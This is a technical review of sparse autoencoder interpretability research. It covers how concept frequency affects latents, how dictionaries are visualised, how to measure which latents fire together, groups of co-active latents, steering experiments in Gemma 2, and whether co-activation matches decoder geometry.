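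Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects whether it has its own latent. They took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. At each dictionary width, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fire. In the widest dictionary, about 12 million latents ever fire, so the threshold is slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents that ever fire.

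A dictionary can therefore have many latents for one concept and none for related ones. The dictionary with eleven latents for San Francisco had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. Wider dictionaries do sometimes add latents for new concepts. The two wider dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the narrowest. The reconstruction can also represent a concept that has no latent of its own, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

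A region of a map is crowded partly because its subject was common in the text used to train the SAE. It is unclear how much the crowding also reflects which subjects Sonnet itself represents in most detail, because Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE on text very similar to Sonnet's own training text.

Researchers also disagree about what the splitting shows about the model. Anthropic conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an ideal set of very specific features, which the model stores in tight clusters. A narrow dictionary would then summarize them. Alternatively, the specific latents may be combinations. The model might represent "the" and "physics" separately, and the SAE might merge them into one latent, as in the example of Sunday opening hours.

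The researchers accepted that the sparsity penalty could have this effect but thought that a separate feature for "the in physics" was useful to the model itself. With one feature for "the" and another for physics, the model's next-word scores would be the sum of the scores for "words that follow *the*" and "words common in physics". A dedicated feature allows sharper predictions. This argument is strongest for a one-layer model, because later layers in a deeper model could combine the two features. There may also be no final set of features. If the underlying variable is continuous, features could keep splitting as long as the dictionary grows.

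### Later ways to browse a dictionary

Yan and colleagues replaced the flat layout with a ball mapper graph. The method chooses some latents as centres and draws a ball of radius ε around each, so that every latent is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a latent. *TopoAct* (2019) had already used related graphs for the activation vectors of image models.

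The advantage is that membership in a ball depends on distances in the original space, so the links stay the same however the nodes are arranged on the screen. The result still depends on the choice of centres and of the radius ε. By default, the tool shrinks the radius by a tenth at a time until no node holds more than five latents, so the eleven San Francisco latents would be spread over at least three nodes. Node size is therefore a poor measure of cluster size.

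The tool also displays only part of a dictionary. The user lists concepts, and the tool retrieves latents whose written explanations are similar to them. Yan and colleagues applied it to dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Latents for food and for electronic devices were mixed together in early layers and more clearly separate in later ones. One node at the border between food and animals contained "sugar", "honey" and "bee". In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters where the graph showed several smaller ones.

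These are selected cases, and the paper does not test them against chance. Selecting latents by category can help produce a gap, because it removes any latents that lie between food and electronics. Yan and colleagues also traced a path of overlapping balls from computer science to mathematics and read it as a sign of how the model relates the two fields. But any two nodes in a connected graph have a path between them, and small steps add up, so three turns of 30 degrees can lead to a perpendicular direction. The path would be stronger evidence if it were shorter than paths between unrelated fields, or if it passed through more sensible topics than they do.

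*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead offers a browser of "feature families", with arrows from general latents to more specific ones. The links depend on how often latents fire together, so they cannot result from the layout, though they could still result from how often each latent fires.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses UMAP to see how additional training data changes the arrangement of risk-related latents in models that detect suicidal ideation in text. The paper describes the maps as mainly exploratory and qualitative, which is sensible because UMAP can arrange the same dictionary differently from one run to the next. A difference between two maps means little unless it is larger than this variation between runs.

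UMAP does not produce visible clusters from every dictionary. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. When UMAP was applied to their latents' decoder directions, it produced "structureless point clouds". The paper's explanation is that the directions are almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.0007. This is incomplete, because UMAP uses only nearest neighbours, and the mean over all pairs reveals little about those. Still, the result suggests that the clusters on the Anthropic maps are probably not just an effect of the layout. Statistical tests of whether related latents cluster in space give firmer evidence, because they don't depend on the layout.

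The author then drew a different map by linking latents that fire together and letting the links pull them into place. The latents form visibly separate groups on this map because the author had already sorted them into modules and drew only the links within each module.

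## Measuring which latents fire together

Researchers run the language model on text to find out which of an SAE's latents fire together, because the SAE's weights do not show this. They record when each latent fires and count the joint firings of each pair. The counts depend on the text, on how firing is defined, and on how close together two firings must be to count as joint.

### From text to counts

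The counting starts from a table X with one row for each stretch of text, or window, and one column for each latent. An entry is 1 if the latent fires in that window and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the table by itself gives all the counts at once:

C = XᵀX

The entry Cᵢⱼ is the number of windows in which latents i and j both fire, and Cᵢᵢ is the number in which latent i fires.

The choice of text limits which relations can appear. Li and colleagues used 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, whereas Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used one biology textbook. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used single prompts, such as a question about the capital of China. They correlated the activations of latents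 in adjacent layers across the prompt's tokens and linked pairs with a correlation above 0.9. In a text this short, two latents that fire only on the word "China" can easily exceed that threshold, even if they behave differently on other text. The method suits finding what is active on one prompt, and Deng and colleagues checked the resulting groups by switching them off. It would be a poor guide to how two latents behave in general.

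The simplest definition of firing is any activation above zero, but many activations are very small. Li and colleagues counted a latent as firing when its activation was above 1. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used a threshold of 1.5 to reduce noise when they looked for groups of co-active latents in GPT-2 small. Some latents have much larger activations than others, so one latent might never reach a fixed threshold that another almost always exceeds. For this reason, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, counted a latent as active when it reached 20 per cent of its own maximum activation.

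A relative threshold can also mislead, because a latent's maximum activation comes from a single token and one outlier can make the latent look rarer than it is. A high threshold of either kind also changes what the latent represents. For example, without its weak activations, the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet would lose its relation to similar bridges.

### How the window changes the question

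Clarke and colleagues used a window of one token, where joint firing means that the model's activation at that token contains both directions. Li and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens, in which the "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents of the invented shop dictionary would also count as a pair. Joint firing in such a block mostly reflects a shared topic.

Winnicki and colleagues measured co-activation in windows of several sizes, all built from sentences. A latent is present in a sentence if its strongest activation exceeds the latent's own threshold, and it is present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in any sentence within it. Two latents that share many chapters but few sentences belong to the same subject but describe different things.

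The reverse inference is less safe, because latents that fire together on a token also fire together in the document. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted a latent as present in a document if it fired anywhere in it. Some of their document-level pairs fired mostly on the same token or on consecutive tokens. The latents in these pairs had different labels but referred to the same concept or responded to the same rarer token. Anyone studying topics has to remove such pairs first.

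Large windows also make latents look common. A latent that fires on 1 per cent of tokens, scattered at random, is present in 92 per cent of 256-token blocks, and two such unrelated latents appear together in 85 per cent of blocks. The effect is weaker in practice because real latents fire mostly in certain texts, but a raw count of shared blocks is still hard to interpret without a baseline.

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) compares latents by the words that surround their strong activations. By this measure, two latents can be similar even if they never fire in the same window.

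### Ten numbers for one pair

Suppose that in 10,000 tokens, latent A fires on 100, latent B fires on 200, and the two fire together on 50. If they fired independently, we would expect them to fire together on 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2 tokens, so they fire together 25 times as often as expected.

The table lists the common ways of turning these counts into a score. N is the number of tokens. A fires on n_A of them, B on n_B, both on n_AB, and neither on n₀, which is 9,750 here. The last column shows each measure's value if there were 2 joint firings, the number expected by chance.

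| Measure | Formula | Example | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to chance | N · n_AB / (n_A · n_B) | 25 | 1 |
| Probability of B given A | n_AB / n_A | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Probability of A given B | n_AB / n_B | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Jaccard similarity | n_AB / (n_A + n_B − n_AB) | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Dice score | 2 n_AB / (n_A + n_B) | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| Overlap coefficient | n_AB / min(n_A, n_B) | 0.50 | 0.02 |
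| Simple matching | (n_AB + n₀) / N | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Phi coefficient | (N · n_AB − n_A · n_B) / √(n_A · n_B · (N − n_A) · (N − n_B)) | 0.34 | 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | log₂ of the ratio to chance | 4.6 | 0 |
| Normalized PMI | PMI / −log₂(n_AB / N) | 0.61 | 0 |

Simple matching is misleading for latents that rarely fire, because it counts every token on which neither fires as agreement. For A and B, there are 9,750 such tokens. Their simple matching score would be 0.97 if they never fired together, and only 0.99 if B fired every time A did.

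Jaccard similarity ignores tokens on which neither latent fires. It is high only if two latents fire on nearly the same tokens, which makes it useful for finding duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses it for this purpose on SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINO. About 1,700 latents for CLIP and 700 for DINO had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with another latent under the same parent in the hierarchy, and the paper treats these as potentially redundant. The Dice score ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard, so the choice between them matters only when the score's value is used, not just the ranking.

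Jaccard similarity understates the relation between a general latent and a specific one. If a specific latent fires on 10 tokens and a general one fires on the same 10 and 990 others, their Jaccard similarity is 0.01. Their overlap coefficient is 1, because it divides the number of shared tokens by the number on which the rarer latent fires. This coefficient equals the larger of the two conditional probabilities, and Jiang and colleagues call it "conditional occurrence". Keeping the two probabilities separate also shows which latent is the general one. In the families that *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes, specific latents fire with their general latent but rarely with each other, so a search for groups whose members all fire together would miss these families.

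Balcells and colleagues use conditional probabilities to look for logical relations between latents in adjacent layers. They call the probability that the later latent fires when the earlier one does "sufficiency", and the probability that the earlier one fires when the later one does "necessity". In one GPT-2 small example, a layer 2 latent for Estonia fired almost only when two layer 1 latents both fired, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones, which resembles a logical AND. But high necessity alone is weak evidence of a relation, since an earlier latent that fires on 99.9 per cent of tokens would have high necessity for almost every later latent.

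Phi avoids that mistake because it subtracts the joint firings expected by chance. It is the ordinary correlation between two columns of the table X, and Li and colleagues found that it matched the geometry of the decoder directions better than the other measures they tried. Its range depends on how often the latents fire. In the example, phi would reach only 0.70 even if B fired every time A did, because B also fires on 100 other tokens. If they never fired together, phi would be −0.014. Phi is therefore almost the same for two rare latents that exclude each other as for two that are unrelated. No other measure could reliably tell these cases apart here either, because independent latents with 2 expected joint firings would have none about 13 per cent of the time.

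PMI measures how far the co-activation count exceeds what would be expected by chance, given how often each latent fires. Jiang and colleagues compared its normalized form with conditional occurrence on a million pairs of latents from 5,000 Pile documents. Conditional occurrence doesn't correct for frequency, and more pairs scored high on it, which made it harder to choose a good cutoff. They therefore relied mainly on normalized PMI and looked for pairs that scored high but had dissimilar labels. To test the method, they mixed 10 artificial texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis, into 990 texts from the Pile, and it recovered the planted connections.

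### Direct and indirect dependence

All these measures compare two latents and ignore the rest of the dictionary, so they cannot show whether the two are related directly or only through something else.

Suppose 10 per cent of the tokens in a text are code. Latents A and B each fire on 20 per cent of the code tokens, independently of each other, and never elsewhere. Among 10,000 tokens, 1,000 are code, each latent fires on 200, and both fire on 40. That is ten times the 4 expected if they were independent across the whole text, and it gives a phi of 0.18, even though the two latents are independent within code.

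Real corpora produce the same effect. In the Pile, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for questions and answers co-occurred with latents for software. The texts were discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a major source for the Pile. The co-occurrence reflects the contents of the corpus and does not show that the model connects questions with software.

If one knows the common cause, one can count within code and outside it separately. Partial correlation is another way to remove its influence. If r_AB is the correlation between A and B, and C marks the code tokens, then

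r_AB·C = (r_AB − r_AC · r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

In the example, A and B each have a correlation of 0.43 with C. Since 0.43² is 0.18, the same as r_AB, the partial correlation is zero.

This works only if something in the data marks the common cause. Suppose the dictionary's "code" latent fires on a random half of the code tokens, as it might if other latents had taken over part of its role. The partial correlation is then about 0.11, and more than half of the indirect link remains. Correcting for a third latent can also create a link. If A and B fire independently, each on 10 per cent of tokens, and a general latent fires exactly when at least one of them does, their partial correlation given the general latent is −0.90, because B must be firing whenever the general latent fires without A.

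To correct for every other latent at once, one can invert the covariance matrix of the activations. The result is the precision matrix Ω, and the partial correlation of latents i and j given all the others is −Ωᵢⱼ / √(Ωᵢᵢ Ωⱼⱼ). If the activations are jointly normal, two latents with a partial correlation of zero are independent given the others. A sparse precision graph links only the pairs of latents whose entries in Ω are nonzero.

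With tens of thousands of latents, direct inversion is unstable without a great deal of data. A common alternative is the LASSO method, which predicts each latent from the others by linear regression, with a penalty on the size of the coefficients that sets most of them to zero. Two latents are linked if each helps to predict the other.

An exploratory forum post applied this method to a Gemma 2 27B dictionary of about 131,000 latents. To save computation, it first selected candidate neighbours for each latent by ordinary correlation. It then repeated the analysis on 30 random samples of text, each time with a control that shuffled every latent's activations separately. Judging by the controls, about 96 per cent of the 204,609 links found in at least one sample could be accidental, compared with about 3.5 per cent of the 57,047 found in at least two. All 30 samples shared 302 links.

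Repetition thus removes most accidental links, but the stable ones are not necessarily direct. SAE activations are zero most of the time and never negative, so they are far from normally distributed. The Ising model, which describes pairwise couplings between on/off variables, does not assume normality. Selecting by correlation can exclude a pair whose direct relation is hidden by an opposite indirect one, or the latent that explains a link. The post stresses that stability across samples of one corpus is no evidence that the latents match the model's features.

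### What goes wrong in practice

Latents that fire almost everywhere have high co-activation counts with many other latents. Clarke and colleagues used Jaccard similarity partly for this reason. It lowers the score between a frequent latent and a rare one, but two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens still have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. Deng and colleagues removed latents that fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large corpus. This filter is simple, but it discards any frequent latents that carry real information.

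Winnicki and colleagues filtered by subject instead. They compared the biology textbook with textbooks on world history and geology, then reviewed the candidate latents that were common in the biology text, more typical of it than of the others, or concentrated in particular chapters. Because they selected latents partly for being concentrated in particular chapters, it is less surprising if the resulting graph separates the chapters.

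Special tokens cause a different problem. Many models read a marker at the start of every text. Nothing comes before it, so the model's activations there are always the same and the same latents fire. Suppose two otherwise unrelated latents each fire twice per text, once on the marker and once on an ordinary word, which is different for each latent. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.33 because of the marker alone. Clarke and colleagues found so much co-activation of this kind in Gemma 2 2B that they had to exclude special tokens from their counts. They didn't need to do this for their GPT-2 small SAEs, because the marker was absent from the training data.

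Pairs of rare latents can get high scores by chance. If 1,000 latents each fired on one random token out of 10,000, about 50 pairs would fire on the same token, and each would have a perfect Jaccard similarity, phi and normalized PMI. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint firings may be spurious. Between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small, at least 96 per cent of pairs had ten or fewer joint firings in 2 million tokens, and 86 per cent still did in 10 million.

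They chose 10 million because using 100 million changed the correlations by only 0.00019 on average. But most of the correlations are close to zero, so a small average change is little evidence that the few strong ones are stable. Requiring a minimum number of joint firings is a more direct safeguard. The random error of a count is roughly its square root, which is about 14 per cent of the count for 50 joint firings and 50 per cent for 4.

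More text helps with rare pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's width. A dictionary with a million latents has about 500 billion pairs. Balcells and colleagues compared 24,576 latents in each of 12 layers with those in the next layer. This gave more than 6 billion pairs, and storing four measures for each took about 100 GB. They processed 4,096 tokens at a time, added the results to running totals and discarded the activations, which avoided storing 3 trillion activation values.

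Sparsity reduces the computation needed to count co-activations when the window is one token. If 41 latents are active, only 820 pairs need updating, however wide the dictionary is. In a longer window with 2,000 active latents, about 2 million pairs need updating.

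## Groups of latents that fire together

A table of scores for millions of pairs is too large to read, so researchers turn it into a graph by linking latents that often fire together, then look for groups of linked latents. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did this in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), an early study that later work builds on. They wanted to know whether every latent can be interpreted on its own or whether some make sense only as part of a group.

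### From pairs to groups

Clarke and colleagues used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and seven SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths doubling from 768 to 49,152 latents. They counted how often each pair of latents fired on the same token and linked the two with a weight equal to their Jaccard similarity.

The first graphs had very many weak links, so the researchers removed every link weaker than a cutoff. They adjusted the cutoff until the largest group had at most 200 latents. Two latents belong to the same group if a chain of links connects them, even if they rarely fire together. Most latents ended up with no links.

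The number of latents that stand alone depends partly on this rule, because a higher cutoff isolates more of them. The rule also affects narrow and wide dictionaries differently, because a group of 200 latents would be 26 per cent of the narrowest GPT-2 dictionary but 0.4 per cent of the widest. Regardless of the cutoff, many pairs fired together much less often than they would if latents fired independently, and some fired together more often.

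In wider dictionaries, the groups were smaller and a smaller share of latents belonged to one, though this share eventually levelled off. The average pair also fired together less often, but mostly because wider dictionaries contain more pairs. If 30 latents are active on each token, an average pair fires together on one token in about 680 in the narrowest dictionary and one in 2.8 million in the widest, whether or not the latents are independent. Pairs that fire together more often than expected also became rarer, which is better evidence that latents were less related in wider dictionaries.

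One reason, Clarke and colleagues suggest, is that a narrow dictionary may have room only for a "red" latent and a "circle" latent, which fire together on red circles. A wider dictionary can have a "red circle" latent. The two latents in the narrow dictionary then form a group because the SAE has too few latents, and the group does not necessarily reflect how the model represents red circles.

To see what a group represents, they collected tokens on which its latents fire. Each token gives a list of activations, one for each latent in the group. They plotted these lists with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the lists vary most. Part of the pattern in such a plot doesn't depend on what the latents respond to. For example, three latents that fire one at a time produce three arms. The tokens between the arms, where several latents fire at once, are more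 informative.

### Between "some of" and "all of"

One group in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. Its central latent, or hub, seems at first to represent "one of", but it fires on all of these phrases. The other latents fire in addition to it:

| Phrase | Other latents that fire |
|---|---|
| "one of five" | "one of a number" |
| "some of" | "some of" |
| "many of" | "some of" more strongly than "all of" |
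| "almost all of" | "all of" more strongly than "some of" |
| "all of" | "all of" |
| "each of", "both of" | "one of a number" and "all of" |

"Many of" and "almost all of" activate the same latents and differ only in the latents' relative strengths, so recording only whether each latent fires would lose the difference. Clarke and colleagues sorted the phrases by searching the text for particular words, so the match between the amounts the phrases express and the activations doesn't come from how they interpreted the latents.

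The order of the amounts probably comes from the model, because an SAE can rebuild the activation for "many of" from the "some of" and "all of" latents only if that activation lies roughly between the other two. The amount of mixing, however, depends at least partly on the SAE. The researchers examined a second SAE for the same layer of the same model, with an L0 of 22 instead of 80, and found a similar group with much more distinct categories.

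Other groups track quantities less clearly. Five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small fire inside web addresses, such as on the characters after "twitter.com/". Most of them are active in different parts of the string, so together they indicate how far along the string a character is. Clarke and colleagues had not yet measured how accurately one could recover the position from these latents.

In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, two latents vary in strength with the size of number words from "two" to "ten". The dictionary also has a latent for "one", but it is not in the group. To find out why, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect number words. The latent for "one" was closer to the classifier's direction than any other latent, but it rarely fired with the others in the group. They suspect feature absorption. Whatever the cause, a search for latents that fire together can miss one on the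 same subject.

### A latent that marks a missing space

GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with a space in front and "Monday" without one, as it appears after an opening bracket, for example. A group of eight latents in layer 0 covers both forms. Seven of them each fire on a different day, and their activations place the days on a ring in calendar order. The eighth, the hub, fires about as strongly as that day's latent when the space is missing.

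The hub's strongest activations are mostly on the word "Tuesday", so anyone who looked at it alone and labelled it by its strongest examples would probably dismiss it as a duplicate "Tuesday" latent. This is the clearest case for interpreting latents as a group. The group interpretation is also easy to check, because it depends only on whether a token starts with a space.

The arrangement also saves latents, since the group uses 8 and separate latents for both forms of each day would use 14. The drawback is that a second latent has to fire whenever the space is missing. Saving latents matters less in a wider dictionary, so there is less reason to use a hub, which fits the finding that groups shrink with width.

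Clarke and colleagues found a similar hub for the months. The months group leaves out May, although the dictionary has a latent for it. Other hubs distinguish "-ise" from "-ize", "-ist" from "-ism", and "German" from "Germans".

### The senses of "how"

Some groups seem to separate the meanings of a word. Five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small fire on "how". Together they cover questions ("How did you guys meet?"), degree ("how difficult this issue is") and manner ("how doctors can ethically use"). When a use falls between these meanings, several latents fire at once. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens when the meaning is ambiguous, as in "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement. They also suggest that the mixture may show the weight the model gives each possible reading.

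The evidence for this is weak. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and "how" comes before "I train you" or "did you guys meet". The mixture at "how" can therefore depend only on the text up to that point, so it matters little whether the whole phrase looks ambiguous to a reader. If this interpretation were right, one could use such mixtures to detect that a model is unsure what an instruction means.

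A mixture of latents may still reflect uncertainty about what comes next, but it may also reflect a definite property that has no single latent in the SAE. For example, "many of" activates two latents, although its meaning is no more uncertain than that of "some of".

One could test the idea by measuring the model's uncertainty separately, for instance from how spread out its next-word probabilities are, and checking whether mixtures are more common when uncertainty is high. One could also insert a sentence before the text that settles the meaning and see whether the mixture disappears.

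The labels need testing too. A group in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires at the end of possessives, and Clarke and colleagues describe three of its latents as responding to objects, specific people or groups, and generic people, respectively. But all eight of their examples for specific people end in "'s", including "Buyer's Premium" and "Owner's Manuals". All eight for generic people end in a bare apostrophe, including "Jones'", a specific person's name. The two latents may therefore distinguish spellings rather than kinds of people.

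The researchers also picked all these groups by hand. For Gemma, they looked through plots of groups with five to seven latents for ones they could interpret, and they generally found Gemma's groups harder to interpret. The examples are good evidence that meaningful groups exist, but they don't show how common such groups are. Clarke and colleagues conclude that most latents are still interpretable individually, even inside a group.

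### Graphs across layers

Groups can also span layers. Balcells and colleagues linked latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small and found, for example, a "panic" latent in each of the first six layers, with correlations of at least 0.96 from one layer to the next. Such close counterparts were fairly common, but at a correlation threshold of 0.95, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80 per cent did in the later layers. An algorithm for finding densely linked groups returned one for the programming language C++, but also one that combined the unrelated names "Allen" and "Adams". When the researchers switched off single latents, higher correlations were weakly associated with larger effects on the next layer. This test misses a latent's effect if a second latent duplicates it.

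They also tried comparing decoder directions across layers, but early results were not promising. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) examines the limits of this method. Another approach is to train one dictionary on several layers, which avoids having to match separate dictionaries afterwards. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes such SAEs, called crosscoders, as a way to follow features through the model.

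### Switching groups off and on

Latents that fire together do not necessarily affect what the model writes. Deng and colleagues tested this by manipulating groups of latents in Gemma 2 2B. Each prompt gave three examples and asked for a fourth, such as the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, followed by "The capital city of China is". To build groups from a prompt, they kept every latent in each layer that was among the five most active on at least one token. They then linked latents in adjacent layers whose activations were closely correlated, removed latents that fired frequently, and called each remaining set of connected latents a component.

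They then switched off each component and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. Typically only two or three components per prompt had a large effect. The researchers chose by hand those that seemed to represent the country and the relation, such as "capital city". For the final China component, they kept only the latents common to the prompts about China's capital, currency and language.

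Switching components off changed the answers in a sensible way. Gemma originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. Without the China component, its top answers were Madrid (39 per cent), Warsaw and Rome, all capitals. Without the "capital city" component, the top answers were "the" (12 per cent), "China" and "Beijing".

Next, using differently worded questions, Deng and colleagues switched off one component and amplified another by setting its latents to a fixed fraction of their highest activation in the original prompts. When they replaced China with Nigeria in this way, the model answered a question about China's main language with "English" (71 per cent), which is correct for Nigeria.

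They could also change both the country and the attribute in a question. When they asked about China's currency but amplified the components for Nigeria and "capital city", the top answer was "Abuja", at 70 per cent. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that matched the amplified components.

| Task | Country or word replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
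| Translation of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transformation of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The method works well for facts about countries and poorly for verbs. When Deng and colleagues replaced only the relation, the success rate for synonyms, antonyms and the past tense was zero. When they replaced the verb as well, it was 2 per cent for synonyms and still zero for the other two. They point out that a "French" component can promote French words in general, whereas the right synonym depends on the verb and its context. Some components may also represent something other than their label. When the researchers amplified the "sink" component and asked for a past tense, they got "sought" and "slid", which suggests that the component represents words beginning with "s".

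The country results replicated in Gemma 2 9B, with success rates of 93, 97 and 92 per cent. In the smaller model, switching off the country-fact components left accuracy at 100 per cent on the verb task and reduced it to 93 per cent on translation. The verb components were much less specific. Without them, the model answered only 73 per cent of the country questions correctly.

These success rates are best cases, because the researchers chose the amplification strength that worked best on each task. Replacing a country succeeded 96 per cent of the time at a strength of 0.10 but only 54 per cent at 0.20. Replacing relations worked across a wider range of strengths.

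It is also unclear how much the grouping itself contributes. Deng and colleagues manipulated only the single latent with the largest effect for each country or relation, and succeeded in 83 per cent of cases for countries, 83 per cent for relations and 75 per cent for both together. They take the gap of 10 to 15 points as evidence that the model spreads a concept over many latents. But a component runs through several layers, while the single latent acts in only one. If the component consists largely of one feature that persists from layer to layer, like the "panic" latents, manipulating the component mostly repeats the same change. To separate the two explanations, one could manipulate the best latent in every layer, tuning the strength separately, and compare the result with the full component.

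Another useful control would be random groups with the same number of latents in the same layers. This matters most for experiments that only switch latents off, since any large disturbance can change an answer. It matters less when the researchers obtain a particular new answer, because a random disturbance would be very unlikely to make the model answer "Abuja" to a question about Chinese currency.

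Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, while most relation components were confined to the last quarter to half of the model. This is consistent with the model identifying the country before working out which fact about it is requested.

### A graph of a biology textbook

Winnicki and colleagues used groups of latents to map the whole subject of biology. They ran a biology textbook through a model with Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 20 and 21, each with about 65,000 latents. They shortlisted up to 30,000 latents with the subject filter described earlier, then used an automated check to keep only those whose concepts were visible in their example sentences and specific to biology. They then linked the remaining latents that often fired in the same sentences.

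The resulting map resembles the book's table of contents. The latents active in the chapters on inheritance, biotechnology, the endocrine system and the respiratory system cluster in different regions. Within the respiratory region, the areas active for the four subchapters overlap but have separate peaks.

However, the filter had already favoured latents concentrated in particular parts of the book, and the material for the later check included chapter titles. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering used chapter divisions but note that they did not use the labels to build the graph.

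Even an unfiltered graph of latents might separate the chapters, because sentences in the same chapter share a vocabulary. A graph of ordinary words, linked when they appear in the same sentence, would probably separate them too. Comparing the two graphs would show how much of the structure comes from the model rather than the book.

To add direction to the links, Winnicki and colleagues also built a second graph. It uses a transcoder, a sparse network similar to an SAE that predicts the change from one layer to the next instead of rebuilding its input. On a given token, the evidence that latent a in layer 20 supports latent b in layer 21 through the transcoder's latent k is

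E = gₐ · Aₐₖ · tₖ · G_bk · g_b

Here gₐ and g_b are each 1 if the corresponding SAE latent, a or b, is active and 0 otherwise, and tₖ is the activation of transcoder latent k. Aₐₖ measures how strongly the decoder direction of a excites k, and G_bk how strongly the output of k excites b, with negative values set to zero. The product is positive only if a, k and b are all active and both connections are positive. Summing it over tokens and transcoder latents gives the weight of the link from a to b.

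This is stronger evidence of a connection than firing in the same sentence, but Winnicki and colleagues do not claim that the links are the model's unique causal structure. One reason for caution is that the formula records only whether b is active, so it counts the route through k even if b would have fired anyway, for instance because its feature was already present in layer 20. Removing k's contribution and checking whether b still fires would test whether b depends on that contribution.

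## Whether latents that fire together also point the same way

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that two latents can share a direction and never fire together, or always fire together even though their directions are at right angles. Their proof does not show how often either happens in a real dictionary. To study this, Li and colleagues grouped the latents of one SAE twice, once by which ones fire together and once by direction, and compared the results.

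### Two groupings of one dictionary

They used the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. They counted joint firings in 256-token blocks, taking at most four blocks from each of 50,000 Pile documents. They then scored each pair of latents with phi (the correlation between their firing patterns) and four other measures.

They then applied spectral clustering, which treats the scores as link weights and divides the graph into a chosen number of groups by cutting links with as little total weight as possible. This step does not use the decoder directions. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. The code-and-math group appeared with all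 five measures.

Spectral clustering always returns the requested number of groups, so the existence of groups is not a finding. What matters is whether the decoder directions reflect them too. Li and colleagues clustered the latents again, this time by cosine similarity, and compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information, I, measures how much one learns about a latent's group in one grouping from its group in the other. Since two unrelated groupings also agree a little by accident, AMI subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

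AMI = (I − E[I]) / (H − E[I])

Here E[I] is the average mutual information of random groupings with the same group sizes, and H is the average entropy of the two groupings. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average.

They also trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 80 per cent of the latents to predict a latent's firing group from its decoder direction. They tested it on the rest and averaged the accuracy over groups so that a large group would not dominate. Phi gave the best match between firing and direction in both tests. Its AMI was 954 standard deviations above the average with shuffled cosine-based labels, and its classifier accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the average with random decoder directions.

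### What 954 standard deviations rule out

These numbers measure how certain it is that a relation exists, and with 16,000 latents, even a weak relation can be extremely certain. Suppose both groupings split 16,384 latents into equal halves. The standard deviation of the AMI across shuffles would be about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations would correspond to an AMI of about 0.06. About 64 per cent of the latents would be in matching halves, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Counting the matches would put the same result only about 37 standard deviations from chance, because mutual information grows with the square of a small departure from chance.

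The two baselines are also easy to beat, because shuffled labels and random directions both describe a dictionary in which direction and firing are unrelated. Any relation between the two would rule them out, including an indirect one through a third property such as how often a latent fires. Li and colleagues found in an appendix that, in another layer 12 SAE, rare and frequent latents lie differently relative to the main axes of the model's activations. If frequency also affects which group a latent joins, the groupings would agree for that reason alone. Shuffling labels only among latents with similar frequencies would control for this.

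Above all, neither baseline distinguishes the model's organisation from the SAE's. A dictionary could pass both tests because the model stores related features close together, because code and parliamentary debates rarely appear in the same text, or because SAE training gives similar directions to latents that fire on similar inputs. A stricter baseline is an SAE trained on a model with random weights. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) includes this comparison for the small language model SmolLM2-135M.

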